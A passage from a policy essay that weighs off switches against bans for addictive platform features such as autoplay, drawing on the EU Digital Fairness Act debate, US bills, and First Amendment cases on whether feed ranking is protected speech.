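Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes the blacklist but thinks the off switch wrongly puts the burden on users, who each have to find the setting and turn off features that companies designed and tested. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the privacy rules. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for features to be off by default if they encourage people to spend time or money.

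The Commission considered that option for everyone and rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that in the Commission's consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. But these people chose to respond and already favoured regulation, so they are a poor sample of users. To find out what users want, the Commission would need to ask a random sample of them, preferably after they had tried an app with these features on and off.

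She is right that many people won't use a switch. Hardly anyone uses the limits already on their phones, and a switch doesn't help people who don't know they have a problem. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) add that engagement-driven business models predictably produce manipulative and addictive designs, which suggests that companies will keep inventing features for people to switch off.

The comparison with cookie banners is less convincing. Sibony and colleagues point out that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines these parts of the Act, so a company that buried the switch would break the law. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits once someone showed them the tool, so an easy-to-find switch might do better than today's tools.

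Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company that exploits lonely users through a feature could defend itself by telling a regulator that the users could have turned it off. She wants the Act to make clear that an off switch does not excuse manipulation. Libertarians have no reason to object, since few of them would excuse a phone scammer because the victim could have hung up.

### Does it go too far?

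Technology companies including Apple, Google and TikTok objected in the public consultation that the EU already has laws against these practices, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that fall under older consumer and privacy laws. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface.

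*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out further objections from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The Act would count people as vulnerable if a misfortune or difficult circumstance impaired their judgement, and CCIA Europe says this could include addiction or financial distress. It fears that companies would have to monitor users closely to find out who was vulnerable. That would be a strange result for a law meant to protect people from companies that know too much about them. Under the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, companies would not have to process extra personal data for this purpose, and legislators could extend this provision to the whole Act.

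CCIA Europe also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could prohibit reminders to check a security warning or turn on two-step login. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and an exception for security messages would address it.

Two associations of games companies were harsher. In the joint statement that gave Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) its title, they predicted that millions of European players would have fewer games and less choice. But the strictest rules on games protect minors. Adults could still buy loot boxes (packages of unknown virtual items), although sellers would have to disclose the odds and let players disable the boxes.

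DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another trade association, argued in a letter that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence for the Act not robust enough. The opinion it cites dates from October 2024 and concerns an earlier review of consumer law, not the estimates that accompanied the proposal two years later. The opinion is still a reason to examine those estimates carefully.

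Most of these complaints concern companies' costs or legal uncertainty. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE raises the objection most relevant to adults' liberty. It advises legislators to design any rule carefully because potentially addictive features also have benefits. An off switch preserves those benefits better than a ban, since a man who likes his Spanish-learning streak can keep it.

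### Two American laws

The US Congress has considered going much further than Europe. In 2019 Senator Hawley, whose later book Gordon criticised, introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act. It would have banned infinite scroll, most autoplay and badges that reward use, with no exception for adults. It would also have made platforms limit each user to thirty minutes a day. Congress did not pass it.

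The ban on infinite scroll would have restricted adults more than the time limit, because they could not have opted out of the ban. The time limit sounds harsher, but it was a changed default that an adult could have raised or removed, though it would have come back on the first day of every month.

Thirty minutes was also an odd choice. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment used the measured apps for 153 minutes a day, and the estimates imply they would have chosen about 105 in advance. That time was spread over several apps, so a limit of thirty minutes for each might have suited some people. Heavy users of a single app would have had to remove the limit every month, and would probably have learned to do so without thinking. Asking each person to choose her own limit would have fitted the evidence better.

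In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, because the government had a legitimate fear that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users, and not because it found that adults needed protection from the feed.

The government had also argued that China might covertly manipulate what Americans saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not relied on this argument. He wrote that what one person calls covert manipulation of content, another calls editorial discretion. The case therefore shows that the United States can force the sale of a platform on national security grounds, but it is not a precedent for closing one because adults spend too much time on it.

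### Is ranking a form of speech?

American platforms have a defence whether or not their users choose freely. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the speech of companies as well as individuals from government restriction. If ranking videos is a form of speech, a law about ranking restricts speech.

The Supreme Court supported part of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The majority said that platforms make protected editorial choices when they compile other people's posts according to their own standards, much as a newspaper does. But it said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked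 about such feeds in a separate opinion, giving the example of an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts he will like.

A judge in California has since had to answer this question. The state bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and Meta, TikTok and Google asked the court to block that rule. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit had largely refused an earlier request from NetChoice, a trade association to which Meta and Google belong. It held that judges must examine each platform's feed and decide how far it expresses the platform's own message and how far it reflects users' preferences.

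The companies described the messages they said their feeds expressed. TikTok's was that the videos fitted its values and that it thought the user would find them informative or entertaining. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the feeds expressed no such message. He said the companies had relied on software to predict what would keep each person engaged, rather than deciding what was interesting, and that the result was "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

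*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his example of cat videos. A platform promotes them because its algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. By contrast, a decision to remove videos about self-harm carries a "moral valence".

The companies have appealed. According to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026), Davila also refused to suspend the rule in the meantime. His ruling concerns minors, but whether a feed expresses a company's message cannot depend on the viewer's age. If the higher courts accept his reasoning, platforms will also find it harder to challenge rules for adults on the basis of their own speech rights.

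### Can a platform be both editor and mirror?

Calvert objects that real feeds mix the two. A platform first removes or demotes posts under its own standards, then orders the rest by predicted reactions. X's published code works roughly this way. Its prediction of whether a user will reply depends on the user, but someone at X decided how much to lower the score of a second post by the same author.

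So a platform can be both, and courts should ask which part of its work a law restricts. A law that barred X from demoting racist posts would interfere with editing. A law that barred it from using records of how long each person looks at a post would mostly interfere with mirroring. An autoplay rule would interfere with neither, because it affects only when the next video starts.

Davila's distinction between moral and other judgements is the weakest part of his reasoning. A magazine editor who prints photographs of cats only because they sell copies makes no moral judgement, but the First Amendment still protects her. Davila's better argument is that the prediction ignores what a video means. The editor knows she is printing cats, whereas a system that uses only viewing records would promote a lecture on tax in the same way if people watched it for as long. However, this argument applies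 only to systems that ignore content, and X now labels posts that fish for replies, which requires software to examine their content.

Each side also has to reconcile its position in court with what it or its allies argue elsewhere. Gordon defends feeds by saying that they give people what they already want, which comes close to saying that feeds only reflect their users, while the companies tell judges that they are editors. Being treated as editors can also weaken the companies' protection from lawsuits. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, and concluded that TikTok could not rely on the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

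Critics have the opposite difficulty, because if a feed only reflects the woman's interests, it is hard to see how it could manipulate her or change her politics. They can answer that a system may affect people without communicating anything to them. Designers can make a slot machine hard to leave, for example, even though it expresses no opinion. "Mirror" is then a misleading word for a good legal point, because a feed picks out the interests that produce the most engagement and neglects others, such as the woman's wish to mend her tap.

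Matthew Lawrence said on a Hoover Institution podcast that he thinks a state could not easily forbid an app to show certain content, but might regulate the timing of notifications or rewards. His reason is that users do not know a company has varied the timing to keep them coming back, so the company has expressed nothing by it. On this view, the better a company hides a technique, the weaker its claim that the technique is speech. But the argument needs a limit, because readers rarely notice how a novelist times her revelations, and a novel is clearly expression.

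His host, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, doubts that governments should protect people from manipulative speech, except in cases such as fraud. He compares feeds with religions. Some churches deliberately build habits of prayer and attendance and ask for a tenth of their members' income, and critics say that some exploit emotional weakness. Yet a state could not make a church warn people that tithing may be habit-forming. Lawrence replies that the Supreme Court let Oregon apply its general ban on the drug peyote to religious users, so a state could ban an addictive technique as long as the ban covered everyone.

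Volokh's comparison is a strong objection to any law against persuading people too well, but a weaker one to a rule about autoplay, which restricts no idea or attempt to persuade. Lawrence's reply also implies that a rule that applied to TikTok but exempted Netflix would look more like hostility to one kind of speaker than a general rule against a technique, an implication that supporters of regulation may dislike.

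### What adults have a right to receive

Even if a feed is not the company's speech, the videos in it are somebody's speech, and adults have a right to receive them. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations make this argument for teenagers, who rely on recommendations to find other people's speech. The argument is stronger for adults, because the state cannot cite immaturity or parental authority to justify restricting them.

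It also gives the libertarian an objection that does not depend on the companies' own speech rights. Personalised ranking may be how the woman discovers a plumber in another country who explains dripping taps unusually well. A ban would leave his video online but make her much less likely to see it. She could object to that even if a court had decided that the company expresses nothing by recommending the video.

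The right to receive speech can count even against a default that adults can change. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Adults could still get the material, but having to ask the government for it would deter them. A rule that switched personalised feeds off until an adult turned them on would also require adults to ask. The differences are more important, though, because the rule would not single out any opinion and adults would be asking an app, not the state.

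The rules that limit adults least are not always the safest in court. In an earlier ruling on the California law, Davila blocked a provision that compelled companies to disclose information, although disclosure takes nothing from users. Lawrence notes that the Ninth Circuit also objected to the law's rule on displaying likes, because the rule depended on the content the platform showed. American courts are very suspicious of such rules. They are more lenient with rules that don't depend on content, but still ask whether the law burdens much more speech than it needs to.

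### An off switch and a ban

Suppose a legislature is considering two bills. One would require every video service to let users turn off autoplay, and the other would ban autoplay for everyone.

The autoplay switch easily satisfies the presumption of liberty because each viewer decides for herself. The ban doesn't, since it overrides people who like autoplay, so its supporters have to show what the feature does. The company could test this by turning autoplay off for a random half of its users and asking both groups the next day how they felt about their evening. If the two groups watched about the same amount, neither measure would be needed, and the ban would also annoy people.

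The voluntariness test does not support cutting the woman's single evening short, since she lost only fifty minutes and some sleep. Her case would be different if she had lost an hour's sleep to autoplay every night for years while repeatedly trying to stop. The switch would help her in either case if she used it. The ban would help too, but it would also apply to viewers who are content with their evenings.

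Whether autoplay manipulates people depends on how manipulation is defined, but a legislator can require an autoplay switch without choosing a definition. To defend the ban as soft paternalism, she would have to show that autoplay kept most viewers watching against their own judgement. Proof that the company intended to exploit those viewers might justify a fine, but would not show that other viewers wanted to lose the feature.

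Harm to others doesn't strengthen the case for either bill. The woman may join the app because her friends use it, but she is no worse off if they leave autoplay on, so autoplay doesn't create a collective trap.

In the earlier example, autoplay kept 30 of 100 viewers watching against their judgement and saved the other 70 a tap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of those 30 viewers would find and use an off switch in the settings, and that 24 of the 30 would turn autoplay off if the app asked them directly.

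| Rule | How many of the 30 it helps | What the other 70 lose |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in the settings | 10 | Nothing |
| Switch, with a question to every viewer | 24 | A few seconds, once |
| Ban | 30 | Autoplay |

The first row shows why critics complain that a switch leaves the work to users. But the ban helps only six more people than the question does, so the case for it depends on how much it helps those six. Tapping for each video is a small burden, and some people would think the ban worth it if the six were losing their jobs through lack of sleep. If they were losing a trivial amount of time each day, it would be hard to justify imposing even a small burden on the other 70.

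The switch would also be more likely to survive a speech-rights challenge in an American court. Either bill could apply to all videos regardless of content, and both would leave every video available. A judge might decide that autoplay expresses nothing, and then the company's own speech rights would not protect it from either bill. If the judge decided that autoplay does express something, the next question would be whether the state could achieve its aim with less restriction, and the company's lawyers would cite the switch as the less restrictive option.

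The legislature should therefore pass the first bill, with a requirement that the app ask every viewer whether they want autoplay, and reject the second. If most people turned autoplay off when asked, that would be a reason to make "off" the default. A ban would need evidence that the people the question didn't help were suffering serious harm, and that help aimed only at them would not work.

The switch is also too easy to reverse. The woman would probably turn autoplay off in the morning, when she regretted the night before, but she could turn it back on at midnight. The time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment avoided this problem because changes took effect only the next day. An app could offer her the same delay for autoplay, as long as she was free to refuse it.
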